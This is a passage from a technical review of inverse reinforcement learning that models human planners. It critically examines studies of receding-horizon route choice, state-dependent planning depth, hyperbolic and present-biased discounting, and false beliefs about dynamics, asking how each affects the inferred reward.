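Barnes and colleagues ran the largest test of a planning horizon on human routes, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive covered 9.7 km in 13 minutes and crossed about 100 road segments. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, goes through these steps for each recorded route:

1. Under the current reward, find the best total reward from every segment to the destination. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, does this cheaply and gives $V_0$.
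2. Apply the soft update $H$ times, and turn the final action values into Boltzmann probabilities.
3. Build a policy that makes $H$ turns with these probabilities and then follows the best route until it arrives.
4. Start this policy from every segment of the recorded route and add up how often it is expected to use each turn.
5. Add up the turns again, but let the driver's actual turn come first and the policy take over afterwards.
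6. Raise the reward of turns that are more common in the second count than in the first, and lower the reward of turns that are less common.

The reward stops changing once the driver's real turns lead, on average, to the same roads as the predicted turns.

Older methods are special cases of this planner. With $H = 0$ the planner makes no errors, as in maximum margin planning. With $H = 1$ the driver applies the Boltzmann formula to the next turn and expects to follow the best route from there. With $H = \infty$ the planner is the maximum-entropy model. The next table gives results for nine metropolitan areas, using the richest reward, which combines a neural network with free edge rewards.

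| Planner used in fitting | Driving: routes matched | Driving: loss | Two-wheelers: routes matched | Two-wheelers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise ($H = 0$) | 46.8% | – | 52.2% | – |
| One noisy turn ($H = 1$) | 49.88% | 2.970 | 55.46% | 2.689 |
| Receding horizon | 50.30% | 2.881 | 55.64% | 2.661 |
| Maximum entropy ($H = \infty$) | 50.07% | 2.889 | 54.90% | 2.920 |

Barnes and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 10 and 100 segments. The model with a horizon of 10 was the most accurate, and it trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model. They suggest that people may consider all paths within some distance and make approximations beyond it. On the average drive, ten segments cover about a kilometre, or possibly more, because the researchers merged segments that had only one way out.

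The receding horizon's lead is small. On 360,000 validation routes, it matched about 830 more drives than the maximum-entropy model (p = 0.051). For two-wheelers, its lead over the one-turn model had a p-value of 0.122, and Barnes and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. They argue that their p-values are conservative because all the planners were tested on the same routes. But they describe no separate set of routes for choosing the horizon, so some of the lead may come from picking the best of three horizons.

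Other modelling choices mattered far more than the length of the horizon. With the same receding horizon, replacing a linear reward with the richest one raised the share of matched drives by 4.8 percentage points, about 20 times the gain from shortening the horizon. The error-free planner did much worse than the noisy ones, though it matched 48.5% of drives with a simpler reward.

The planner is also less short-sighted than its name suggests, because beyond ten steps it still follows the exact best route to the true destination. Dijkstra's algorithm finds that route with little computation, but a driver would need to know the whole map to do the same. So $H$ sets how many steps ahead the driver's choices are noisy, but the modelled driver plans to the end of the trip at every setting.

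The accuracy figures don't test the planner directly either. To score a fitted reward, Barnes and colleagues compute the single best route under it and check whether the driver took that route. They do this the same way for every $H$, so the horizon affects accuracy only through the inferred reward. The small differences in accuracy suggest that the inferred rewards rank routes similarly. Only the loss tests the noisy policy itself, and for driving it was almost the same with the receding horizon as with the maximum-entropy model. For two-wheelers, the maximum-entropy model did clearly worse, but a single noisy turn did nearly as well as the chosen horizon of ten steps, so the result doesn't support ten steps in particular.

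Numerical trouble could explain part of the maximum-entropy model's deficit. Suppose two streets lead from a junction back to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5. Every extra loop doubles the number of possible paths but multiplies the weight of each one by $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. The total weight therefore grows by 21% per loop, and the model predicts a driver who circles forever. Barnes and colleagues prove that the loss becomes infinite in such cases, and they saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero. Planners with a finite $H$ can't fail this way. The researchers managed the problem with careful initialisation and learning rates, but the finite-horizon planners' lead of 0.2 percentage points could still come from being easier to train.

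These data are also problematic as evidence about human foresight because Google recorded the trips during active navigation. Someone who follows the app's directions needs no foresight, because the app has already planned the whole route. The paper's headline gains, 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, aren't evidence about the planning horizon either, since they compare the new system with hand-tuned route costs.

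### Pedestrians and drivers in simulators

Kim and colleagues used publicly available recordings of people who had to plan for themselves. Their method, state-conditional adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (SC-AIRL), lets the planning horizon change from moment to moment. They fitted it separately to each of the 52 people in the pedestrian task and each of 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

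The pedestrians had 30 seconds to reach the top of a map. They scored points for progress and for time left over, and lost between 100 and 1,000 points if a car hit them. Every 0.2 seconds, the highway drivers chose to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Their score grew with the square of their speed. They drove recklessly, and 72% of the episodes ended in a collision.

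SC-AIRL trains four policies on one shared reward. Each policy has its own depth $h$, which is 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. During training, a policy gets explicit credit for the rewards of the next $h$ steps, and a learned estimate called a critic stands in for everything after that. A small network, the router, then learns from the person's actions how much weight to give each depth in each state:

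$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

Kim and colleagues compared this with simpler versions: a single planning depth, a mixture of depths whose weights stay fixed within each episode, and standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which never truncates planning. The scores are averages over training runs, measured on road layouts or traffic scenarios that were not used for fitting.

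| Model | Pedestrian: loss | Pedestrian: accuracy | Highway: loss | Highway: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon | 15.67 | 54.9% | 4.42 | 62.9% |
| Single depth (5 or 12 steps) | 2.11 | 61.0% | 2.68 | 65.4% |
| Depth weights fixed per episode | 1.66 | 61.7% | 1.74 | 67.5% |
| Depth weights set per state | 1.58 | 64.7% | 1.51 | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.95 | 68.9% | 0.62 | 79.4% |
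| Uniform guess | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 | 20% |

Among the models that infer a reward, the one whose planning depth depends on the state had the best likelihood and accuracy in both tasks. In the highway task, it had a lower loss than the full-horizon model for every participant in every training run.

SC-AIRL's likelihood is still only slightly better than that of a uniform guess, and worse than that of a guess based on how often people take each action. On the held-out highway episodes, people did nothing 79.4% of the time. Predicting from the overall frequencies of the five actions, while ignoring the traffic, would give a loss of 0.77, about half that of SC-AIRL. Always predicting "nothing" would match more actions than any of the reward-learning models, and as many as behaviour cloning. For the pedestrians, the overall frequencies would give a loss of at most 1.27, compared with 1.58 for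 SC-AIRL.

### How much of the gain is foresight

Most of the improvement in likelihood comes from correcting overconfidence. Suppose we keep only the full-horizon model's most probable action in each state. We give that action a probability of 54.9%, which is how often it is correct for pedestrians, and divide the rest equally among the other four actions. The loss falls from 15.67 to 1.31, which is better than SC-AIRL's 1.58. The same treatment lowers SC-AIRL's loss to 1.14, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 14.1 to 0.17 without any change in how far either plans. On the highway, the gap shrinks from 2.9 to 0.19.

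Averaging several policies also reduces overconfidence. If one policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action a person took and another assigns it one in a million, their log losses are 0.1 and 13.8, which average 7.0. The average of the two policies gives the action a probability of 0.45, for a log loss of 0.8. The mixture seldom gives an action a near-zero probability, because all of its policies would have to do so.

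Kim and colleagues report enough detail on the highway task to separate this effect from that of state-dependent depth. In two training runs, a full-horizon model with the same form of reward had a loss of 4.38. The loss fell to 2.68 with a single depth of 12 steps, to 1.56 with the four depths mixed with equal weights in every state, and to 1.47 with the router. The single depth therefore accounts for 58% of the improvement, equal-weight averaging for 38% and state-dependent depth for about 3%. Kim and colleagues did not include a baseline that averaged four full-horizon policies from different training runs, which would have shown whether the mixture needs different depths.

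Accuracy is better evidence for SC-AIRL, because averaging and recalibration improve it less. In one highway run, the router matched 72.0% of actions and the equal mixture matched 68.8%. But foresight may not explain this gap. The router has 1,572 parameters and learns directly from human actions, much like the behaviour-cloning network, which has 1,605. It can raise accuracy by picking whichever of the four policies acts most like the person in a given state, even if the person's planning depth hasn't changed.

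$h$ also probably doesn't measure how far a policy looks ahead. The critic is meant to estimate all the reward that comes after the $h$ steps, and Kim and colleagues show that if it did so perfectly, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. Depth therefore matters only because the critic is imperfect, and $h$ sets how much a policy relies on observed rewards and how much on the critic's estimate. A single short depth may predict people better because it makes training more stable. None of the planners in this study or the Google Maps study is strictly truncated, so neither study tests whether people ignore what lies beyond a few steps.

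Kim and colleagues also let the fitted models control the pedestrian on held-out roads. Participants crossed successfully 52% of the time. The full-horizon agents' success rate was 27 percentage points higher, and the SC-AIRL agents' was 8 points higher. This suggests that people plan less far ahead than the full-horizon model assumes, although a less random agent would also cross more safely. The behaviour-cloning agents did 14 points worse than people when they drew actions from their predicted probabilities, and 7.5 points better when they always took the most probable action. That difference of about 21 points came from randomness alone.

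### Inferred depth as a personal trait

If the inferred depth reflects something real about a person, it should agree with other measures of that person. The inferred depths of more anxious pedestrians varied less from state to state (correlation −0.30, p = 0.03). The correlation was weaker and no longer significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for task score. They also simulated participants whose depth did not depend on the state and found a correlation of −0.24, so a negative correlation can arise without state-dependent foresight.

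The correlation was stronger in versions of the router that predicted people worse. A router that stopped training early had the lowest held-out loss (1.50) and a correlation of −0.08. Training for 10,000 steps raised the loss to 2.20 and strengthened the correlation to −0.34. The reported version, trained for 500 steps, lies between these two. Kim and colleagues chose 500 steps partly because it made the depth measures more consistent across training runs.

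The inferred depth also changed in opposite directions when people were in danger, falling when a car was next to the pedestrian and rising when the highway driver came close to the car ahead. The router may simply have detected caution in both tasks, because the shallower pedestrian policies had learned to wait more near cars and the deeper highway policies had learned to brake more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person whose depth never changed, but whose choices became noisier near vehicles, could produce the same kind of shift.

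### The reward under a shorter horizon

Kim and colleagues measured the reward shift for each participant by correlating the rewards that two models assigned to the same states and actions. Training is partly random, so they also correlated rewards from repeated runs of the same model.

| Rewards compared | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and full horizon | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SC-AIRL, different training runs | 0.80 | 0.87 |
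| Full horizon, different training runs | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two planners' rewards is training noise. Changing the planner altered the reward no more than retraining the same model did for highway drivers, and slightly more for pedestrians. A standard correction for this noise divides the correlation between the two models' rewards by the geometric mean of each model's own run-to-run correlation. The corrected correlation is 1.00 for drivers and 0.91 for pedestrians.

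The SC-AIRL and full-horizon rewards both favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten combinations of road position and distance to the nearest car, even though participants waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. In both models, then, waiting is part of the plan for getting across, and the inferred preference is for moving. The two rewards differed most clearly at the kerb. When the pedestrian was off the road with a car very close by, the preference for moving forward was much weaker in SC-AIRL's reward (0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1) than in the full-horizon one (0.20).

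The reward shift was likely to be small here however far ahead people plan. Besides the learned reward, every policy received a fixed penalty for collisions, and the pedestrian policies also got a bonus for crossing quickly, so neither model had to infer those goals from behaviour. The critics also supplied an estimate of the distant future, even at the shortest depth. At junction A, where the truncated driver has no such estimate, the inferred dislike of the side street doubled. In addition, a correlation stays the same if one model doubles every reward or adds a constant to all of them, so it would not show those shifts.

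## Time-inconsistent planners in choices over time

A driver who discounts later minutes by a fixed factor per street may choose a slow route but has no reason to abandon it halfway. People often plan to save money or exercise and then abandon the plan. Time-inconsistent planners reproduce this with discount functions under which a person's ranking of two future rewards can change as the rewards get closer.

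### How a preference reverses

The hyperbolic discount function, $1/(1+kt)$, falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes a single cut between now and later, and discounts exponentially after that:

$$d(0) = 1, \qquad d(t) = b\,\delta^t \quad \text{for } t \geq 1$$

The present-bias factor $b$ is below 1 for a person who gives extra weight to the present, and $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor.

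Evans and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. The table gives the discounted value of each payment when the $100 is available today and when both are a month away.

| Discounting | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.95 per day | 100 | 104.5 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 1$ per day | 100 | 55 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
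| Quasi-hyperbolic, $b = 0.7$, $\delta = 1$ | 100 | 77 | 70 | 77 |

The exponential discounter prefers $110 in both cases. The other two plan to wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away, but take the $100 once it is available. Skalse and Abate cite Strotz (1955) for the result that only exponential discounting never produces such a reversal. A planner with a truncated horizon is therefore also time-inconsistent, since a reward it had ignored can come within its horizon.

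### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

The discount function alone doesn't determine what a person does, because a plan also depends on what the person expects to do later. Evans and colleagues write the value of action $a$ in state $s$, seen from $t$ steps earlier, as

$$EU_{s,t}(a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kt} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',t+1}(a')\big]$$

and assume Boltzmann noise, so that $P(a \mid s,t) \propto e^{\beta EU_{s,t}(a)}$. When the person actually acts, $t$ is 0. The two types of planner differ only in how they predict the next action $a'$. A naive planner draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', t+1)$, and so assumes that the later self will weigh everything from today's viewpoint. A sophisticated planner draws it from $P(\cdot \mid s', 0)$, which is how the later self will really choose.

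In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person can join a gym, for a reward of −1, or go home. A member can then exercise, for a reward of −16 and another of 30 one step later, or go home. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. With these numbers and $\beta = 1$, Evans and colleagues' recursion gives the following behaviour.

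| Planner | Expected chance of exercising after joining | Chance of joining | Actual chance of exercising after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 88% | 68% | 27% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 27% | 39% | 27% |

Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, who sticks to the ranking made at the start and would therefore join and exercise.

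Suppose a modeller observes the naive planner's behaviour and assumes no discounting. Members exercise only 27% of the time, so the modeller infers that exercise and its benefits are together worth −1, when the true total is 14. To explain why people keep joining, the modeller must also give membership a reward of about +1, when its true reward is −1. Membership would still need a positive reward if the modeller assumed exponential discounting, because an exponential discounter who doesn't find exercise worthwhile at the gym won't find it worthwhile in advance either.

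### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues' example is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A walker called Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops to eat at one of the donut branches on the way. This is odd even if she wanted a donut, because the other branch was closer to where she started.

Each restaurant gives an immediate reward and a delayed one a step later, so donuts can be tempting and still be worse overall. In an invented example, donuts give 6 at once and then −2, a total of 4, while the café gives 2 and then 7, a total of 9. The nearer donut branch is 5 steps away, the other branch 6 and the café 8. With $k = 1$, Alice values the café at 0.92 from her starting point and the nearer donuts at 0.71, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the donuts are worth 5 and the café,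 two steps further on, is worth 2.4, a reversal that a naive planner doesn't foresee.

Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She knows that Alice's route would end in donuts, which are worth 0.61 from the starting point. A detour that avoids both branches reaches the café in 10 steps and is worth 0.77, so she takes it.

Evans and colleagues also work backwards from the route, fitting the reward and the planner jointly with uniform priors within fixed bounds. From Alice's route, they infer that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts. Beth's detour likewise limits how much she can value the café at a given discount rate, since if she valued it highly enough she could have walked straight past the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may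 not know it, her detour could also be explained by her being on her way to eat noodles.

The reward shift comes from three walks in which the same person ends up at the donut shop twice and at the café once, by taking Beth's detour. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise, which also makes its predictions of future visits less certain.

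A probability of 0.59 is only weak support for the café. It also depends on the prior, and rises when Evans and colleagues give high noise a lower prior probability. "Prefers" here means that the café has the higher total reward before discounting. This definition favours what the person wants when planning at a distance over what they want at the donut shop's door, and we can't tell from the walks which of the two is right. Skalse and Abate make the same point about the gym, where the question of which policy is best no longer has a single answer.

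The human data in this study are people's judgments of the walks, so they don't test how well the model predicts walkers' behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café and then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing the walker's tastes or beliefs. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's ranking was similar, because temptation explains these routes only within a narrow range of rewards.

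In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 27 of them (54%, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points) inferred that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model's 0.59, but the margin of error also includes an even split. The result does show that about half of the observers did not take the walker's most frequent choice to be the preferred one.

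### Predicting choices between dated payments

Held-out tests of discounting on people's choices mostly use money. In the standard task, a person chooses between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, gave 25 hypothetical choices like this to each of 1,000 people recruited online. Each of five groups saw a different wording, such as a choice between $5 today and $10 in four weeks, or between $10 in four weeks and 50% less today.

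They compared exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting with three heuristic models, which compare the two options directly without computing a discounted value for each. Their own heuristic model, called ITCH, gives the log odds of choosing the later payment as

$$w_0 + w_1(x_2 - x_1) + w_2\frac{x_2 - x_1}{\bar{x}} + w_3(t_2 - t_1) + w_4\frac{t_2 - t_1}{\bar{t}}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the delays, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{t}$ the averages of the two. The formula can produce growing patience without a discount function. With weights of 0.1 on the money terms, −0.1 on the time terms and no constant, the chance of choosing $20 tomorrow over $10 today is 68%. If both payments move ten days later, it rises to 72%, because one day is a smaller fraction of the average delay.

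Ericson and colleagues fitted each model to a random 75% of the choices, tested it on the other 25% and repeated this 100 times. The test choices were held out, but the same people and wordings appeared in both the fitting and test data. The three heuristic models predicted better than all the discounting models in every group, and ITCH did best.

This would be a problem for reward inference. ITCH's percentage terms depend on both options, so the model does not define a value for $20 on its own, and fitting it yields attention weights instead of the reward a modeller wanted.

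The ranking did not hold up in a reanalysis. Wulff and van den Bos (2018) point out in *Modeling choices in delay discounting* that Ericson and colleagues scored the models by the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the choice, which favours overconfident predictions. If someone takes the later payment 70% of the time, predicting 70% gives an average gap of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives 0.30. Ericson and colleagues had also fitted one set of parameters to everybody, which can distort the discount function. If half the people multiply a payment's value by 0.5 for each week of delay and the other half by 0.9, the average weight falls by 30% in the first week but only 19% in the third, so a group of exponential discounters looks hyperbolic.

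Wulff and van den Bos refitted the models to each person separately and scored them by held-out negative log-likelihood. They also removed the constant $w_0$ from the heuristic models and changed the noise rule in the discounting models. With these changes, all the discounting models predicted better than the heuristic ones. Every model predicted much better when fitted person by person.

The change of noise rule matters beyond this dataset. The original discounting models used Boltzmann noise, which makes the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their values. The power rule that replaced it makes the odds depend on the ratio. Ericson and colleagues' payments went up to $101,000, and a single Boltzmann $\beta$ can't fit choices across that range. If a Boltzmann planner has a 73% chance of picking an option worth $8 over one worth $5, it will practically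 never pick $5,000 over $8,000. Under the power rule, it would pick the larger option 73% of the time in both cases.

The power rule is also identical to Boltzmann noise on the logarithm of discounted value. Its better predictions could therefore mean that people make larger errors when more is at stake, which would change the planner, or that each extra dollar matters less to them when the sum is large, which would change the reward. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a model trained to predict choices in psychology experiments, uses hyperbolic discounting with Boltzmann noise on value differences as its baseline for intertemporal choice. A model could beat that baseline because the noise rule is wrong, so a better score would not count against hyperbolic discounting until that explanation was ruled out.

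Wulff and van den Bos don't claim to have found the right model. The longest delay in the data was six weeks, which may explain why exponential discounting did surprisingly well. Twenty-five choices per person are also few for fitting models to individuals. One of the heuristic models fitted best for a substantial minority of people.

Recent work uses a dataset by Amasino and colleagues with far more choices per person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that 98 people made 13,793 usable choices between a smaller amount today, from $0.50 to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of a day to a year. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) fitted three models to each person and tested them on about 40 held-out choices. Two were drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for an option builds up until it reaches a threshold,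 and they predicted choices better than the third, called LNR. The study did not compare discount functions, so its held-out scores are not evidence for or against hyperbolic discounting.

The dataset can't show a preference reversal directly, because the earlier payment always comes today and no one faces the same pair of payments from further away. It also can't separate discounting by a proportion from subtracting a flat amount for the wait, because the later payment is always $10. Suppose someone is indifferent between $5 today and $10 in 30 days. They might halve the value of any payment delayed by 30 days, or they might subtract a flat $5 for the wait. In the first case they would accept $50 today in place of $100 in 30 days, and in the second they would want $95.

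### Present bias over unpleasant work

Choices about money may also be a poor test of time inconsistency. Someone with savings or a credit card doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so its date is weak evidence of when they will enjoy it. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, reviewed experiments on such choices and concluded that the choices depend partly on factors other than time preference. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found very little time inconsistency in choices about money, but considerably more in choices about when to do tedious work.

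*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides the best-known estimate of how far people foresee their own present bias. Over seven weeks, 100 people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives an estimated present-bias factor $b$ of 0.83. Judging by their predictions, they foresaw at most 24% of this bias. If that share is measured on the gap between $b$ and 1, they expected their future selves to have a factor of at least 0.96, close to the 1 that a fully naive person would expect.

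A modeller who saw only the immediate choices and ignored present bias would overestimate how unpleasant the work is. When the pay comes later, a person with $b = 0.83$ stops working once the unpleasantness of another task reaches 83% of the value of its wage. The modeller would assume it equals the full value, overstating it by 20%. Tiredness has an effect of similar size. People wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when Augenblick and Rabin asked them just after a work session instead of before it, so part of what looks like a stable dislike of the work depends on when they were asked.

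Cerrone (2026) estimated present bias separately for effort and money in a three-day online experiment by paying everyone on the last day. The 80 people in the main analysis chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted they would choose 10% fewer. The estimated present-bias factor for effort was 0.70 and their predictions implied 0.80, so they foresaw about two thirds of their bias. For money, both factors were 0.95 and not reliably different from 1.

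These participants seem much more sophisticated than Augenblick and Rabin's, but the difference between 0.70 and 0.80 was not statistically significant, so they may have been fully aware of their bias. Augenblick and Rabin assumed the same bias for effort and money. Applying that assumption to Cerrone's data changed the estimates to 0.71 and 0.74. This made people look more sophisticated, so the assumption can't explain why the earlier study found so little awareness.

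Both experiments may understate present bias. Cerrone carried out only one randomly drawn decision per day, so each choice had a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. It is still unknown whether people recognise the bias afterwards. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger registered an experiment on this question, *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, in March 2026.

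Augenblick and Rabin report estimates of a model's parameters, and Cerrone compared models on the same choices used to fit them, so none of these figures is a held-out score. The effort experiments give good evidence that people plan more work than they later choose to do, but they don't show how well a naive or sophisticated planner model would predict choices by new people or at new wages.

Procrastination before a deadline would be a harder test, because the planner has to predict a whole sequence of delays. Suppose a task costs 4 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday, when it is due, and $b = 0.7$ with $\delta = 1$. On Monday a naive planner compares 4 with 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and puts the task off. On Tuesday it compares 5 with 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 and puts the task off again, so it does the task on Wednesday at the highest cost. A sophisticated planner foresees on Monday that it would put the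 task off on Tuesday, so it compares 4 with 4.9 and does the task at once.

A planner without present bias would also act on Monday, so it can't be distinguished from the sophisticated one by completion date alone. Someone who fitted a model without present bias to the naive planner's record would infer that Wednesday was the least unpleasant day to work. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, studied this kind of behaviour in students with unpleasant tasks to finish by a fixed deadline. A held-out test could fit a planner under one deadline and use it to predict completion dates under another. The inferred unpleasantness of working on each day would have to stay the same while the planner's comparisons changed.

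### How far behaviour can identify the reward

Skalse and Abate prove that the reward would still be ambiguous even if a modeller knew exactly how a person discounts, whether the person was naive, and the probability of every action. In the gym example, the two rewards in this table lead a naive hyperbolic planner with $k = 1$ to behave identically.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
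| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Join | −1 | 14 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |

The alternative makes both options at the gym worse by 30. The difference between them is unchanged, so members still exercise 27% of the time. At the start, the loss of 30 is one step away and counts for 15. The extra 15 for joining cancels this, so the person still joins 68% of the time.

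Without discounting, the loss counts in full, so the extra 15 no longer cancels it. Joining and exercising is worth 13 in total under the true reward but −2 under the alternative, so the best policy changes from exercising to never joining. A program designed to help the person act on undiscounted preferences couldn't determine from behaviour which policy to recommend.

Skalse and Abate show that this happens in almost any environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps, provided the two discount functions give different weights to the next step. For any true reward, a second reward then produces the same behaviour as the true one under the first function but different behaviour under the second. The result covers naive, sophisticated and resolute planners. If the functions agree on the next step and differ only later, as $1/(1+t)$ and exponential discounting at 0.5 do, Skalse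 and Abate prove it for some environments but not for all typical ones.

These results concern what behaviour alone can reveal when the reward is unrestricted. They don't measure how wrong a fitted reward will usually be, and outside information can remove the ambiguity. In the gym example, a modeller who knows that membership costs 1 and that going home is always worth 0 has only two unknown rewards left, and the two observed probabilities imply that they are −16 and 30.

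That solution needs precise data and the right discount rate. An error of 0.1 in the log odds of joining shifts the inferred benefit by about 1.1, and reducing the standard error of the log odds to 0.1 would take about 460 observed decisions. Assuming $k = 0.5$ instead of 1 changes the inferred disutility of exercise from 16 to 33 and the benefit from 30 to 48, although the difference between them barely changes, from 14 to 15.

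## Planners with false or incomplete beliefs

Beth might have detoured around the donut shops because she didn't know the noodle shop was closed. If so, she planned well given what she believed. A false-belief planner reproduces this kind of error by replacing the true effects of each action with the effects the person expects.

### Values under believed dynamics

The dynamics of a task are the rules that determine where each action leads. Let $\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the person assigns to reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The Boltzmann policy of a false-belief planner is then

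$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta \hat{Q}(s,a)}, \qquad \hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \hat{V}(s')\big]$$

Changing only the dynamics affects every value in the plan. Suppose the driver at junction A wrongly believes that the side street leads to junction C, 5 minutes from the station, instead of B, 2 minutes away. The driver then values the left turn at −2 − 5 = −7 and going straight on at −5. With $\beta = 1$, the driver turns left only 12% of the time.

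A modeller who assumes that the driver knows the map will infer a reward of −5 for the side street instead of −2. The difference of 3 equals the extra time that the driver wrongly expects to spend after leaving the street. A navigation service that used the inferred reward would always route the driver away from the side street, although showing the driver where the street goes would help more.

### Telling a false belief from an odd preference

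Another trip can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the driver wants to visit a shop at C, which takes 4 minutes going straight on and 5 minutes through the side street and B. A driver with the false belief expects that second route to take only 2 minutes, and turns left 88% of the time. A driver who knows the map but dislikes the street values the left turn at −5 − 3 = −8, and takes it 2% of the time.

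The comparison works because the modeller knows the destination of both trips and requires one belief to explain them both. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use the same two conditions in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They first infer what a person believes about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards. They then use this belief to interpret the person's behaviour when the reward is unknown. Their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the correct belief was then usually too hard to learn.

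A single task with a known reward is not enough either. The station trip shows only that the driver values the left turn at 2 less than the main road. The driver could be 3 minutes too pessimistic about the side street or 3 minutes too optimistic about the main road. The fitted belief could even be that every action leads to the best possible state. Adding destinations rules this out, because the same turn can't lead straight to both the station and the shop.

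Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the modelled belief so that the person can confuse the available actions but can't imagine new ones. For example, someone might press "left" and expect the effect of "right". This restriction would exclude the false belief about C, because no single turn at A leads there. It therefore helps only if people's errors take this form.

The method also assumes that beliefs don't change, although a driver who tried the side street once would learn where it goes. Reddy and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for people who have practised with a machine and still find it hard to control.

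### Learning beliefs from actions

Ordinary methods learn dynamics by recording what happened after each action. They can't recover a false belief, because the outcome the person expected may never have occurred. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, works from the actions alone. Each task $i$ has a known reward $R_i$ and its own action values $Q_i$, while all tasks share the belief $\hat{T}$. The algorithm adjusts the values and the belief to minimise

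$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \Big(Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{T}}\big[R_i + \gamma V_i(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

The first term measures how badly the Boltzmann policy $\pi_i$ for the action values $Q_i$ predicts the person's actions. The second, weighted by $\rho$, penalises action values that do not follow from the known reward and the believed dynamics. Without this term, the algorithm could pick any values that matched the actions, as behaviour cloning does, and would learn nothing about the person's beliefs.

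The first tests used simulated users on a 7-by-7 grid with 49 possible targets. Reddy and colleagues scrambled each user's action labels, so that a user who pressed "left" might move down. The algorithm learnt the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and learnt them more easily when the labels were scrambled in the same way everywhere. In another simulation, a user believed that the arrow keys set an object's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

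Reddy and colleagues also tested reward inference on the grid. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed under the assumption that the scrambled users knew the true dynamics, but it learnt accurate rewards when it used the recovered beliefs. A method that fitted beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than this two-stage method, which fits theoretical work cited by Reddy and colleagues on how hard it is to infer both from behaviour. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated users acted almost optimally for their own beliefs and supplied 1,000 demonstrations per task.

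### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

In the human test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each of nine landing sites served as a task with a known reward. Each person played 45 episodes without assistance and 45 with it, and the order varied between people.

Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and represented the players' belief as a probability distribution over these settings. The speed of the game mattered far more than engine power or the other physics parameters. The players' actions made most sense for a game that was slower than the real one and had weaker forces. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and often crashed.

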